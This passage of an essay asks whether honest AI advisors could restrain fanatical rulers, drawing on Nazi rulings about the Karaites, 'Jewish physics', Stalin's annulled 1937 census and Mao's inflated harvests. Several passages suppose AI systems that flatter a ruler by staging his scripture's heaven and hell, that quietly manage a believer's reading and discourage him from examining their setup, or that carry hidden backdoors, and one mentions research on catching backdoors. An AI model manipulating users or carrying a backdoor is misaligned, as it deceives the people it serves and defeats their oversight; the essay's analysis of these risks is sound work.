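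The worst possibilities involve the afterlife. Althaus and colleagues think an extremely sycophantic superintelligence could conceivably build the heaven and hell described in its user's scripture without being asked, and even present itself as God. If the scripture says that the saved can watch the damned suffer, the AI might fill the hell with victims to match.

The example conflates what would please the theocrat with what he wants. He presumably wants to obey God, not just to believe that he is obeying God. If there is no God, or if God detests torture, then a world rearranged to flatter him doesn't give him what he wants. A sincere believer would be appalled to learn that an AI had staged his paradise. Some of his crimes also depend on particular beliefs. Raping a prisoner to ensure her damnation makes no sense to someone who has stopped believing in damnation, though he might still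 want her dead.

Althaus and colleagues reply that many fanatics may reject the idea that knowing more should change one's beliefs. If scripture is the word of God, nobody can improve on it, and a future self who has studied more and left the faith is just a heretic. The theocrat may see no reason to treat this heretic's wishes as his own. If the AI asked what kind of person he wished he were, he might describe someone more devout and zealous.

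Yudkowsky's definition doesn't exclude this. He wanted a person's volition to reflect only the parts of their personality that they would want it to reflect, and the theocrat could ask for his faith to stay fixed. Yudkowsky also considered a man who refuses to admit that the diamond might be in box B and won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be bewildered to find box A empty. He called this man's volition "muddled". Muddled wishes would carry less weight in a system that combined everyone's wishes, but an AI that serves only one ruler has no one else's wishes to weigh against his.

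Much therefore depends on what the AI does first. If it taught the theocrat everything relevant, or simulated doing so, before asking what he wanted, it might get a humane answer. If it first asked which lessons he was willing to accept, it might get the answer he would give today. If he employs the engineers, he can choose the second order. He might do so because it seems the more respectful way to treat God's word, without any wish to deceive himself.

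### How many people want evidence to change their minds

In 2023, Karnofsky predicted that some people would want an AI to promote their religion. He was describing a broader choice for humanity between creating AI minds that help people seek the truth and minds that hold whatever beliefs their makers prefer and try to shape the world around them.

Surveys give some indication of how many people put their beliefs before the evidence. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) measured "actively open-minded thinking", roughly the view that people should look for evidence against their beliefs and take it seriously. According to Althaus and colleagues, 19.2% of participants scored below the midpoint, meaning that on average they leaned towards disagreeing with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs".

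Althaus and colleagues also describe the result more loosely, as showing that around 20% of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should be based on evidence. This overstates the result, because someone can score just below the midpoint and still think that evidence should settle most questions. The other 81% are hard to interpret as well, because it is easy to agree with a principle in a questionnaire. A committed Nazi could sincerely agree that people should consider contrary evidence, since he thinks the evidence supports his views.

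The participants were not rulers, so we can't use the figure to estimate how likely a dictator is to listen. It does suggest that reluctance to revise beliefs is fairly ordinary, and that a ruler needn't be mentally abnormal to have it. I expect the share to be far above 19% among the rulers of fanatical states, because someone who openly doubted the doctrine would be unlikely to come to power.

Surveys about religion find larger numbers. In the World Values Survey, 30% of Americans said they would stick with their religious beliefs when those beliefs conflicted with science. More than half of Iranians and more than 90% of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right in such conflicts. The share was lower in Iran even though clerics rule there and not in Pakistan, so a government's doctrine is a poor guide to what its people think. Some Iranians may also have given the answer that seemed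 safe.

Althaus and colleagues conclude that people often hold false beliefs because they are motivated to, and only sometimes because someone misled them. They cite an estimate that fake news makes up only 0.15% of the media Americans consume each day. If they are right, better information will help less than one might hope, because many people who lack it aren't looking for it.

### Why the truth might win anyway

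Shulman is more optimistic. His best guess in the 80,000 Hours interview was that AI will greatly improve people's understanding of the world and lead them to agree on most empirical questions.

Shulman thinks leaders, including those of China or the United States, could come to trust an AI that their own ideological allies had built or audited. The theocrat could have devout engineers train a model only to predict events accurately, then test it on events outside its training data. Shulman expects that if people of every party and religion did this, and used interpretability methods (ways of examining what a neural network represents internally) to find out what their models represent as true, the models would give the same answers. He compares this to geology, where scientists from religions with incompatible creation stories agree about dinosaurs and plate tectonics.

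This is a good answer to the worry that a ruler would dismiss unwelcome advice as enemy propaganda. If his own clerics' model agreed with the American and Chinese ones, he would have trouble calling the advice a plot. But the answer assumes that his engineers can build a model as good as anyone else's. A country that is behind in AI might have to rely on a foreign system, which could contain a backdoor, a hidden tendency to behave differently when given a secret signal. Shulman said that nobody could yet reliably rule this out. He hoped that a weaker but trusted model could cross-examine a stronger one, because checking an argument is easier than finding it. Redwood Research had already tried something similar, having GPT-4 write programs with backdoors and testing ways to stop them. The researchers made some progress but did not catch every backdoor.

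Honest AI could also make it safer for subordinates to tell the truth. Shulman's example is the first weeks of COVID-19, when local officials in Wuhan may have played down the outbreak to protect themselves. If everyone had known that an honest AI recommended raising the alarm, an official who followed its advice would have been harder to blame. A dictator would benefit from this without becoming more open-minded.

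Shulman also thinks accurate information can change people's values, because values often come with false claims about the world. Opponents of letting women into a profession used to argue that women didn't want to enter it, but if that had been true, there would have been no need to keep them out. Defenders of the divine right of kings had to claim that God had given monarchs a mandate. He expects better tools for checking such claims to weaken every political and religious system at least somewhat.

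I find this more convincing about societies than about rulers. Belief in the divine right of kings faded over generations, and the kings were not usually the first to give it up. When Charles I of England was on trial for his life in 1649, he still told the court that God had entrusted him with his office. A theocrat whose AI keeps him alive for centuries might have time to change his mind, but his subjects would remain under his rule in the meantime.

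### Advisors that protect the faith

Shulman also takes seriously the possibility that believers would choose an AI that protects their beliefs. He notes that few people want a service that openly promises to lie to them. The Soviet party newspaper was called *Pravda*, which means "truth". But he thinks many people would accept a lie if it came with a "fig leaf". A believer could say that his religion is true by faith, that the supposedly honest AI keeps undermining his commitment to it, and that he therefore needs another AI to help him stay good. This second AI would manage what he reads and whom he talks to. Early on, it might get him to stop thinking about how it was set up.

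Such an AI would be built to compartmentalize, reasoning normally about whether a program will run but differently about anything close to the doctrine. It could also remove a long-standing disadvantage of false doctrines. Very few scientists will defend the view that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, so the case for it tends to look amateurish. AI could produce detailed, professional arguments for it in any quantity, unless, as some expect, honest systems outcompete those built to defend a doctrine.

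Shulman's most relevant example is Iran. Suppose the ruling clerics notice that some AIs weaken their users' faith while others strengthen it. They might quickly decide to have more of the AIs that strengthen faith and fewer of those that weaken it, including among their own advisors. The clerics already compete to look loyal, and an AI that made a cleric more fervent would help him do so. Shulman thinks this could lead to a runaway shift towards extremism.

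Shulman's scenario is probably a bigger threat to honest advice than the one in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, where a dictator knowingly orders flattery. Shulman's clerics choose an AI that protects the faith, which they see as an act of piety and not a request for flattery, and their successors grow up with it.

It could also keep reformers out of power. Shulman says that Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system even though he thought it was terrible in many ways, and that the Soviet Union collapsed because he wouldn't use violence to hold it together. A party that used AI to maximize some measure of its officials' loyalty might never promote such a man, or might turn him into a believer first. That would leave later decisions to people the system had, in Shulman's words, "to some extent driven mad".

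When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked what anyone could do about this, Shulman suggested publicizing how these dynamics work, so that authoritarian leaders who would rather not be deluded could avoid it. He added that companies could refuse to sell propaganda systems to states such as North Korea. He thought there might be only so much outsiders could do about a regime already committed to its delusions. Wiblin was somewhat reassured that most people he knows would hate the idea of sealing themselves off from contrary information. Most Iranians may feel the same way, but that offers less reassurance about Iran because they don't choose which advisors the clerics use.

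### Offering the believer vindication

Althaus and colleagues mention that some fanatics could be persuaded to agree to impartial learning if it were presented as a chance to confirm their beliefs. They would be told that if they are right, more knowledge can only vindicate them. Yudkowsky made a similar argument to people who think that one particular text is the source of all goodness. If it is, they need not worry, because people who knew more would come to see it.

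The offer is clever because the believer can accept it without admitting any doubt. Someone who is 90% sure of his religion sees a one-in-ten chance of losing everything he has lived for and may prefer not to find out, while someone who is 100% sure sees no risk. So the offer should appeal most to the people who are usually hardest to persuade.

Unfortunately, they are also the people evidence is least likely to persuade. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, never changes a probability of exactly 1, so a perfectly certain theocrat could agree to learn everything and remain just as certain. Real people are less consistent, and some who claim to be certain would waver. But Althaus and colleagues warn that fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into their existing worldview. The theocrat could, for example, hear all the evidence and decide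 that Satan had corrupted the advisor.

He also has a respectable-looking reason to refuse. If his religion is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and he is better off not seeing misleading evidence. Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox and usually trace it to Saul Kripke. Most of them think the reasoning is flawed, though they disagree about where, and a theocrat would probably use it anyway.

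Even a superintelligent advisor could not settle the theocrat's untestable premises. It could show him that the world is much older than he thinks, but not that God never spoke to a prophet. He might then treat every question the evidence leaves open as support for his beliefs.

A truthful advisor that expected the theocrat to lose his faith could not make the offer in order to have him expect the opposite. That would be misleading, even though more knowledge does tend to vindicate people who are right. If he asked what the advisor thought he would find, it would have to tell him, and the offer would lose most of its appeal. The clerics in Shulman's example could learn what the offer usually leads to without asking, once they had seen how honest AIs affect believers. The offer would probably work best before anyone had much experience of such systems.

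An advisor might do better with smaller tests. Shulman praises preregistration, in which scientists write down their hypotheses before they see the data, because it makes the results harder to reinterpret afterwards. The advisor could ask the theocrat to write down what he expects to happen to a province if he enforces religious law there more strictly, and what result would count as a failure. He would find it awkward to explain away a failure he had defined himself. This would test his policies more than his faith, but it would still be useful, since people die because of those policies.

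### Bargaining with a ruler who keeps his beliefs

A ruler whose beliefs don't change might still be willing to make a deal. The 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that people with different values could gain enormously from trading with one another. Althaus and colleagues quote its example of one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. Together they could build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. On this view it may not matter much if only a few people ever work out what is truly best, because they can bargain with everyone else for some of it.

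A truthful advisor could tell the theocrat what he would gain from leaving unbelievers alone. But some fanatical aims leave no room for a deal. The Nazis wanted a world without Jews, and no deal could have given both them and Jews what they wanted. Even when a deal is possible, fanatics often treat the thing at issue as sacred. Althaus and colleagues cite research showing that offering people something in exchange for a sacred value can backfire because they find the offer insulting. An advisor would have to know this before it recommended paying the theocrat to release his prisoners.

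MacAskill seems to have grown more cautious about trade. In 2018 he suggested dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade, and thought the outcome would be pretty good. By 2025 he was also discussing the danger that some people would change their own preferences, for example by coming to value suffering, so that others would have to pay them not to cause it.

Fanatics can also object to so much that little is left to offer them. Aimen Dean, who joined a strict Islamic study group in Saudi Arabia in the early 1990s, recalls that it banned *The Smurfs*. The group considered the cartoon a Western plot to destroy Saudi society, partly because they thought having one female character among many males promoted sexual freedom. An advisor could have told them with some confidence that there was no plot, though they might still have objected to the female character. The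 group later funnelled members into al-Qaeda, which Dean also joined and eventually spied on for the British.

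## Nazi racial experts and the question of who counted as a Jew

The Nazi regime employed experts on the factual claims behind its doctrine, including professors of racial science, an office for genealogical research and a ministry with specialists on eastern Europe. In one case, officials came to accept that a small people with a religion based on the Old Testament were not Jews, and most of that people survived the war. The case is about the closest thing in history to a test of what happens when a fanatical regime changes its mind about a fact.

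### What racial scientists claimed and could not find

German racial scientists claimed that humanity consists of races with distinct inherited bodies and characters. The best known of them, Hans F. K. Günther, sorted Europeans into Nordic, Alpine, Dinaric and other types by head shape, height and colouring. He described Jews as a mixture of several races, mainly ones he called "Near Eastern" and "Oriental", rather than a race of their own, and he thought most Germans were mixed too. The Nazi party gave him a prize even though his account contradicted what its speakers told crowds about "the Jewish race".

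Nobody found a physical trait that all Jews had and other people lacked. In the 1870s the physician Rudolf Virchow organized a survey of nearly seven million German schoolchildren. About 11% of the Jewish pupils had blond hair, blue eyes and fair skin, compared with just under a third of the others. After the First World War, researchers looked for a distinguishing trait in blood groups. The frequency of each group varies by region, but all of them occur among both Jews and non-Jews, so a blood test could not show who was Jewish. In 1943 and 1944, when the regime had already killed most of its Jewish victims, Otmar von Verschuer, who directed the leading German institute for anthropology, was still looking for racial differences in blood proteins, using samples that Josef Mengele sent him from Auschwitz.

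Primitive methods only partly explain these failures. Witkowski (2014) argues in *Los Karaimów podczas II wojny światowej* (The Fate of the Karaims during World War II) that even by the anthropology of the time, scholars free of Nazi ideology had no grounds for the claims of the regime's racial experts.

### Three Jewish grandparents

The Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 took full citizenship away from Jews and forbade them to marry other Germans, but did not define who was a Jew. A decree that November classified anyone with at least three "racially" Jewish grandparents as a Jew. A grandparent who had belonged to the Jewish religious community automatically counted as racially Jewish. Officials therefore looked through parish and synagogue registers to establish someone's race.

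Under these rules, a grandmother from an old Christian family who had converted to Judaism to marry a Jew counted as racially Jewish. A man with two Jewish grandparents normally counted as a *Mischling*, a person of mixed blood, but as a Jew if he belonged to a synagogue or had a Jewish wife. Two brothers with the same four grandparents could therefore fall into different categories because of whom they had married, a difference that no theory of heredity can explain.

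A believer in racial science could defend the use of grandparents' religion as a shortcut. Jews and Christians rarely married each other in the early 19th century, so the religion of someone born then was a fair guide to ancestry. Many Nazis probably believed in a Jewish race and saw the registers as a way of tracing it. But if the policy had depended on the science, the lack of any biological test should have made someone in the government hesitate, and it didn't. An advisor who told Hitler in 1935 that no such test existed would have been describing a problem his officials were already working around.

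### The Karaites' petition

The rule about religion created an opening for the Karaites, a movement that arose in 8th-century Iraq and accepts the Hebrew Bible but not the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law. Karaites in Crimea, Poland and Lithuania traditionally spoke a Turkic language. Newman (2016) explains in *How Jewish Scholars Helped Save Karaites from the Nazis* that by 1863 the tsars had given them the same rights as Christians, and that many came to stress Turkic origins and play down any connection to Jews.

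Only eleven Karaites lived in Germany when Hitler came to power, most of them manual workers. The historian Yuri Radchenko (2023), in the *New Europe College Yearbook 2022-2023*, analyses a wartime report by their leader, Michael Kovshanly. According to Kovshanly, Russian émigrés working for the Gestapo denounced the Karaites as Jews, and several Karaites lost the right to work.

In September 1938 Simon Douvan, a former mayor of the Crimean town of Yevpatoria, travelled from Paris to Berlin and asked the Interior Ministry to treat Karaites as non-Jews. The genealogical office sent his petition to Gerhard von Mende, an expert on Turkic peoples. Von Mende replied that Douvan's documents proved nothing. He wrote that the Karaites' language and their status under Russian law were not good evidence of descent, and that opinions on their origins conflicted. The office passed a negative assessment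 on to the ministry, but the ministry decided in the Karaites' favour. Witkowski says the reasons are unknown.

The ruling of 5 January 1939 declared that the Karaite sect was not a Jewish religious community under the 1935 decree. It left open whether Karaites were of "kindred blood", since a person's race was to be judged by individual ancestry and biological traits. The ruling still helped Karaites greatly, because a Karaite grandparent no longer counted automatically as a Jew. According to *Karaites*, a summary of a history of the community, it saved the lives of most Karaites in eastern Europe.

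### Scholars under German occupation

The question became far more urgent after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and began shooting whole Jewish communities. At the end of August, officials in Lithuania questioned Seraya Szapszał, the Karaites' spiritual leader, and noted that he spoke pure Russian without any Yiddish. A German circular that September, which Witkowski reprints, described the Karaites' cheekbones and noses and reported that nothing in their movements or manner seemed Jewish. It added that they grew vegetables, many had served as officers, and they had not married Jews in 530 years. It recommended treating them differently from Jews. The claim about marriage was relevant to ancestry, but manner and military service were not evidence of who someone's great-grandparents were.

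On 1 October 1941 the ministry for the occupied east approved an instruction not to equate Karaites with Jews, but killing units did not always follow it. Radchenko writes that Germans shot several dozen Karaites along with about 10,000 other Jews in Kharkiv that winter, and also killed Karaites in Krasnodar. Some Karaites from Kyiv had already died in the massacre at Babi Yar in September. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded the killing unit Einsatzgruppe D in Crimea, considered them a Jewish sect. *Operational Situation Report USSR No. 157*, written by the Germans in January 1942, notes that the Karaites of Yevpatoria still believed their turn had come. Most of them survived, partly because of instructions from Berlin.

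Nazi officials kept reopening the question of who counted as a Jew and asking scholars about it. Alexander Polkanov, a museum director in Crimea whose wife was Karaite, wrote a brochure for an SS officer arguing that the Karaites had Turkic origins. By one account, he also hid most of the museum's books that pointed to Jewish origins.

In June 1942 Herbert Gotthardt, a German scholar in Vilna, ordered Zelig Kalmanovitch to write an essay and a bibliography on the Karaites. Kalmanovitch had been a director of YIVO, an institute for the study of east European Jewish life. As Fishman describes in *Split Identity*, he was now a forced labourer in the institute's building, where he helped sort looted Jewish books into those the Germans would keep and those they would destroy. The Germans also staged a debate in the ghetto between him and Szapszał. Kalmanovitch used whatever sources he could find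 to show that Szapszał was right.

Newman writes that the Nazis consulted three Jewish historians, all of whom supported a theory of the Karaites' Turkic origins that they had opposed before the war. The other two, Meir Balaban and Yitzhak Schipper, were in the Warsaw ghetto. Balaban was a leading authority on the Karaites. One popular theory traced them to the Khazars, a Turkic people whose rulers had adopted Judaism, but he regarded this as only a hypothesis, according to *Karaites in the USSR*. None of the three historians survived the war.

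The Polish anthropologist Jan Czekanowski was more open about his methods afterwards. He recalled that when he discussed the Karaites with Germans in Lwów in 1942, he naturally kept his doubts to himself. He emphasized the Karaites' links to the Tatars because he knew the Germans saw the Tatars as part of a Muslim world whose support they wanted.

In June 1943 Georg Leibbrandt, a senior official in the ministry for the east, told the occupation authorities that Karaites were of Turkic-Tatar origin and that treating them as Jews was out of the question. He also rejected "mixing" between Karaites and Germans on racial grounds. Officials had moved the Karaites from one racial category to another that they still considered foreign.

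### A case where the truth might have killed

The testimony that protected the Karaites was probably false in important respects. *The Sons of Scripture* (Kizilov, 2015) describes the Karaites of Poland and Lithuania as a Turkic-speaking Jewish minority whose "dejudaization" saved them. Small genetic studies also suggest that their ancestry is largely Middle Eastern. They may have some Turkic ancestry too, but that would not mean they had no connection with the Jewish people.

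This case weakens the hope that a truthful advisor would restrain a fanatical regime. Von Mende may have given the most honest expert opinion, that the evidence did not settle the matter, and his opinion went against the Karaites. Fishman shows that Kalmanovitch, normally a meticulous scholar, left out or altered facts to save lives. A truthful advisor could not have done that. It could have refused to answer, or replied that nobody deserves to die for having Jewish ancestors. But if it had answered questions about Tatars and refused those about Karaites, the Germans could have guessed why.

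Accurate answers could also be deadly. In 1938 the German embassy in Warsaw asked Szapszał about Max Krafczuk, a supposed Karaite. Szapszał replied that no Karaite could have such a name, and that Krafczuk was probably one of many people trying to escape their "non-Aryan" origins by fraud. He may well have been right. In 1941 representatives of the Karaites in Kyiv likewise helped the Germans identify "pseudo-Karaites".

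How much influence the scholars had is hard to tell. The ministry had overruled its expert in 1938, and the instruction of October 1941 came eight months before Gotthardt gave Kalmanovitch his assignment. The ghetto historians probably helped preserve an exemption that already existed. Germany also had political reasons to keep it, since it was courting Turkey and the Muslim peoples of the Soviet Union, and the Crimean Tatars were on good terms with the Karaites. The scholars gave officials a respectable justification for a decision that some officials already wanted to make.

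### The Krymchaks and the Mountain Jews

Two other groups had much in common with the Karaites. The Krymchaks were Crimean Jews who also spoke a Turkic language but accepted the Talmud. In the town of Kerch, someone persuaded the German command to have manuscripts about their origins examined. According to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institution, the command then suspended its measures against them and asked Berlin for a decision. Several weeks later, Berlin replied that the policy would not change. The Germans ordered the Krymchaks of Kerch to assemble in the first days of January 1942, but Soviet marines landed in late December and took the town. Only 200 to 300 Krymchaks left while they could. The Germans recaptured Kerch in May and killed the Jews who had stayed. Elsewhere in Crimea, Einsatzgruppe D had already shot more than a thousand Krymchaks in December 1941 alone.

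The Mountain Jews of the Caucasus spoke a language related to Persian. Yad Vashem records that in March 1942 German police and local collaborators killed all 114 who lived on one collective farm in Crimea. Later that year Germans killed hundreds more on two farms in the North Caucasus. But after German troops reached the city of Nalchik at the end of October, the Germans hesitated to kill the Mountain Jews there. Local Muslim leaders vouched for them as one of the native peoples of the region. According to Yahad-In Unum's *Nalchik*, an SS commander reported that they were not Jews but mountain shepherds similar to Turkic ones. Most of those in the city survived, although the Germans had killed dozens before the order to spare them arrived. The Red Army retook Nalchik in early January 1943, so nobody knows whether the decision would have lasted. Feferman's *Nazi Germany and the Mountain Jews*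 (2007) questions whether the Germans had a policy towards this group at all.

Evidence about ancestry does not explain why the Krymchaks died while most Karaites lived. Both were small Turkic-speaking communities that practised a form of Judaism, and historians have proposed both Jewish and Turkic origins for each. The Karaites had rejected the Talmud, which Nazi writers regarded as the source of much Jewish wickedness. They also had a tsarist precedent, a ruling from 1939 and representatives in Berlin who could quote it. The Mountain Jews of Nalchik had influential neighbours whom the Germans wanted as allies. Other Mountain Jews, who died on farms, seem to have had nobody to speak for them in time.

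### "Jewish physics"

The regime found a way to use ideas in physics that its own supporters condemned as Jewish. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, rejected relativity and much of modern theoretical physics as "Jewish" and called for a "German physics" based on experiment. In July 1937 the SS newspaper attacked Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics who taught Einstein's theories. Heisenberg had no Jewish ancestry, so the newspaper called him a "white Jew".

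Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler in a letter, which Heisenberg's mother helped deliver through her acquaintance with Himmler's mother. The SS investigated Heisenberg for about a year before Himmler cleared him. Himmler told his deputy, Reinhard Heydrich, that Germany could not do without a man who could still train a generation of scientists. Himmler also hoped that Heisenberg might work with SS researchers on the World Ice Theory, according to which ice is the basic material of the universe.

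Himmler advised Heisenberg to separate, in front of his students, the results of research from the personal and political views of the researcher. In practice, physicists could use relativity as long as they did not honour Einstein, so the regime could use the equations without anyone having to reconsider what Nazis believed about Jews. Heisenberg later argued in print that someone else would have discovered relativity without Einstein, just as someone would have discovered America without Columbus. Himmler's advice was an unusually explicit form of compartmentalization, and an engineer building an affirming advisor might want much the same rule.

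The campaign against "Jewish physics" certainly did some harm. Heisenberg lost the chance of a professorship in Munich, which went in 1939 to Wilhelm Müller, an opponent of modern theory. But the campaign was already weakening when Germany began its uranium research that year, which is evidence against the common claim that it cost Germany the atomic bomb. At a meeting in Munich in November 1940, supporters of "German physics" conceded that relativity and quantum mechanics were legitimate parts of physics. The army had by then recruited Heisenberg and many other nuclear physicists, and nobody stopped them from using the theories they needed.

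Historians of the project, such as Mark Walker, give more weight to a decision in early 1942, when army officials concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. They never attempted an industrial effort like the American one, which cost about $2 billion. German researchers had also ruled out graphite as a reactor material, partly because of misleading measurements, and depended on scarce heavy water from Norway.

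The regime did far more damage to its physics by driving out physicists. A law of April 1933 removed most Jews from the civil service, which included the universities. Otto Frisch lost his position in Hamburg, and Rudolf Peierls, who was abroad, did not return. In Britain in 1940, they calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of a rare form of uranium, and their work helped start the Allied bomb project. The Nazis could use a Jewish physicist's theory without admitting anything about Jews, but employing the physicist would have been much harder to reconcile with their doctrine.

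### Were the factual claims only excuses?

Perhaps none of the Nazis' factual claims really mattered to them. If the hatred came first and the claims were interchangeable excuses for it, an advisor could refute every claim without saving anyone. Hare's method for arguing with a Nazi would also fail, because it requires an opponent who cares whether his reasons are good.

German antisemitism fits this description well in some respects. In 1916 the army counted its Jewish soldiers after complaints that Jews were avoiding the front, but it did not publish the results during the war. Later studies found that Jews had served in about the same proportion as other Germans, and antisemites went on calling Jews shirkers. Nazi propaganda blamed Jews for both international finance and Bolshevism. The SS newspaper could call a man a "white Jew" and so treat him as Jewish without claiming anything about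 his ancestors. Hitler supposedly dictated a text in February 1945 conceding that genetically there is no Jewish race and speaking instead of a race of the mind, but many historians doubt that it is genuine.

After the war the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, an American court, tried Ohlendorf and other commanders of the killing units. Its judges wrote that the so-called Jewish problem was "not a problem but a fixation".

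The Karaite case shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. If officials had only wanted victims, they could have found another reason to kill the Karaites once the first had failed. Kovshanly did report that Germans shot Karaites in several cities for supposedly helping the Soviets. But Radchenko thinks he exaggerated the numbers, and that he may have chosen this explanation in case the Germans read his letter. Most Karaites lived through the occupation, some a few streets from where their Jewish neighbours had died. The officials who made these decisions cared whether someone was a Jew, and an expert could change their minds about it.

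However, few Germans had ever heard of the Karaites and hardly anyone hated them in particular, so the regime lost nothing by accepting that they were Turks, and doing so may have pleased the Tatars. The experts discussed only which people the policy covered. Nobody asked Kalmanovitch whether Jews had caused Germany's defeat in 1918 or whether they threatened anyone, and the regime would hardly have listened if he had raised the subject. His testimony does not refute the view that Nazis invented reasons for hating Jews, because it did not concern those reasons.

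The answer may also differ between a ruler and the people who carry out his orders. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that fanatical movements include conformists and cynical opportunists as well as true believers. An official who persecutes people mainly because he was ordered to is not defending a hatred of them, so a new ruling from Berlin may be enough to stop him. This is a reason to expect honest advice to work better on a district commissar with a doubtful case than on Hitler. But the commissar would be asking whether the people in front of him were Jews, and an honest answer would not help those who were.

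## Stalin's 1937 census and Mao at Lushan: rulers given unwelcome facts

The officials who spared the Karaites could accept a new fact without changing their beliefs about Jews. Stalin and Mao received accurate but unwelcome reports on a more sensitive subject: how people were faring under socialism. Stalin annulled the 1937 census, and his police shot many of the people responsible for the census. Mao purged the minister who criticized his Great Leap Forward, but within a year and a half he began to abandon many of the policies the minister had opposed.

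### A count that came out 18 million short

Soviet officials held that rising living standards automatically make a population grow faster, so they treated rapid growth as proof that socialism worked. In January 1934 Stalin told a party congress that the country had 168 million people. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) compares this with an internal estimate of 160.5 million for the same date. The population had fallen during 1933. Collectivization, which forced peasants into collective farms, and the famine of 1932–33 had killed about seven million people.

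Stalin may have known that his figure was false. Mikhail Kurman, who worked for the central statistical administration, recalled that Stalin added about eight million on his own initiative and told the head of the agency that he himself knew which figure to give. *Polveka pod grifom "sekretno"* (Half a Century Marked "Secret"; Zhiromskaya, Kiselev and Polyakov, 1996) traces the number to official forecasts. Planners had projected the growth rate of the mid-1920s forward, and the agency's forecast for 1933 was exactly 168 million.

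If Stalin made the number up, he had no false belief about it for an advisor to correct. If he took it from the forecasters, he may have half believed it. Either way, he knew that people had starved. The novelist Mikhail Sholokhov had written to him in 1933 about hunger and torture in the villages of Sholokhov's district. Stalin sent grain, but replied that the farmers were waging a "quiet war" against Soviet power.

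The forecasts implied that the population would reach about 180 million by 1937. The government postponed the census several times and held it on 6 January 1937. Stalin edited the form himself and apparently added a question about religion. About 1.2 million enumerators counted 162.0 million people, about 18 million fewer than expected and 6 million fewer than Stalin had announced three years earlier.

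Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistical administration, had the result checked. His staff compared the census forms with the lists that village councils kept of their residents. In 20,791 councils they found 4,877 people whom the enumerators had missed, or about one for every four councils. According to Tolts's *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census*, demographers who later re-examined the count would raise it by only 0.4–0.5%.

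In his *Report on the Census* (1937) to Stalin and Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of government, Kraval gave the true total but tried to soften it. He noted that the Soviet population was growing faster than those of England, Germany and France, and that the urban population had doubled in ten years. He blamed the gap between forecast and count on the offices that registered births and deaths. For Ukraine, Kazakhstan and other farming regions with poor figures, he cited the expulsion of "kulaks" (peasants the regime classed as rich) and what he called their vicious resistance to collectivization.

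Kraval was partly right about the registration offices. They had missed many famine deaths, and some had stopped working because their staff had died. But Zhiromskaya and colleagues point out that a 1935 decree had accused the offices of the opposite mistake, recording too many deaths and too few births. So the government had already punished one set of officials for figures that, if anything, understated the deaths.

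### More than half were believers

The answers on religion were also awkward for a government that had spent years trying to stamp religion out. A secret memo from the statistical office, *On the Number of Believers in the USSR* (1955), records that of 98.4 million people aged 16 and over, 55.3 million (56%) called themselves believers, 42.2 million called themselves non-believers, and 0.9 million did not answer. Admitting belief was risky, and rumours had spread that the police would take away everyone who registered as a believer. But some young people reportedly claimed to believe to avoid quarrels with their parents.

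An honest advisor could have found some comfort for Stalin in these figures. Belief was less common among literate people (44%) than among illiterate people (84%), and only 24% of literate men aged 16 to 19 were believers. But Stalin may never have seen these results. According to the memo, the archives indicate that nobody reported the results on religion to the government. The demographer Andrei Volkov (1997), in *Kak stalo krivym zerkalo obshchestva* (How Society's Mirror Became Distorted), counts the religion results among the failures that the census exposed, but the population total alone would have been enough to anger Stalin.

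### What the next statisticians learned

In September 1937 *Pravda* published a government statement accusing the census organizers of "crude violations of the principles of statistical science", according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Lost Census*. The authorities also called them enemies of the people who had deliberately undercounted the population. The government annulled the census and kept the results secret for half a century. During the Great Terror of 1937–39 it executed three successive heads of the statistical administration, including Kraval, and arrested many of their colleagues.

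Some of the charges were absurd. *Duty of the Whole People* reproduces an official text accusing the "wreckers" of listing occupations, such as servant and governess, that had supposedly long ceased to exist in the Soviet Union. Yet Molotov's own census form, which Zhiromskaya and colleagues reprint, lists a 41-year-old Latvian woman in his household who worked "for a private person".

The replacement census took place in January 1939. In February the new head of the agency, Ivan Sautin, reported a preliminary total of 167.3 million, according to Statmuseum's *Censuses on the brink of the War*. In March, Stalin told the next party congress that the population was 170 million. The later official result was 170.6 million.

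According to Tolts, the statisticians made up the difference by adding people from special forms meant for checking the count, probably often without justification, and then raising the whole total by 1% for supposed omissions. They also moved the census forms of about 759,000 prisoners from Russia to Ukraine and Kazakhstan to hide how many people those republics had lost. The prisoners reassigned to Kazakhstan made up 6% of its official population. Estimates of the true 1939 total now range from 167.6 to 168.9 million. If the lowest is right, the country still had fewer people than Stalin had claimed for 1933.

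The census that Stalin rejected was therefore more accurate than the one he accepted. Volkov writes that the new organizers learned from their predecessors' fate how dangerous it was to contradict the leadership. They also had fewer chances to do so, because Sautin persuaded the government to drop the question about religion. Felix Corley notes that no later Soviet census included it.

Soviet statisticians kept producing the figures their leaders wanted after Stalin's terror ended. In 1967 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced that average life expectancy had reached 70. It was slightly below that and falling. Tolts shows that the statistical office preserved Brezhnev's figure by changing the period it measured. The office had normally published two-year averages, which would have rounded to 69. Instead it published a figure of 70 for a single year, from mid-1970 to mid-1971, and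 later a four-year average of exactly 69.50, which rounds up to 70. Statisticians were no longer being shot in the 1970s, but knowing which answer their superiors wanted was enough to make them adjust their methods.

### False harvests and Peng Dehuai's letter

Mao had more reason than Stalin to want accurate figures, because he was using them to plan how to feed and industrialize China. In the summer of 1958, Chinese newspapers reported one record harvest after another. One county in Guangxi claimed over 65 tonnes of rice from a single *mu* (about one-fifteenth of a hectare), more than a hundred times a good modern yield. Officials staged such results by digging up nearly ripe rice from many fields and replanting it in one. Anyone who reported an ordinary harvest looked lazy or disloyal next to a neighbour who had reported ten times as much.

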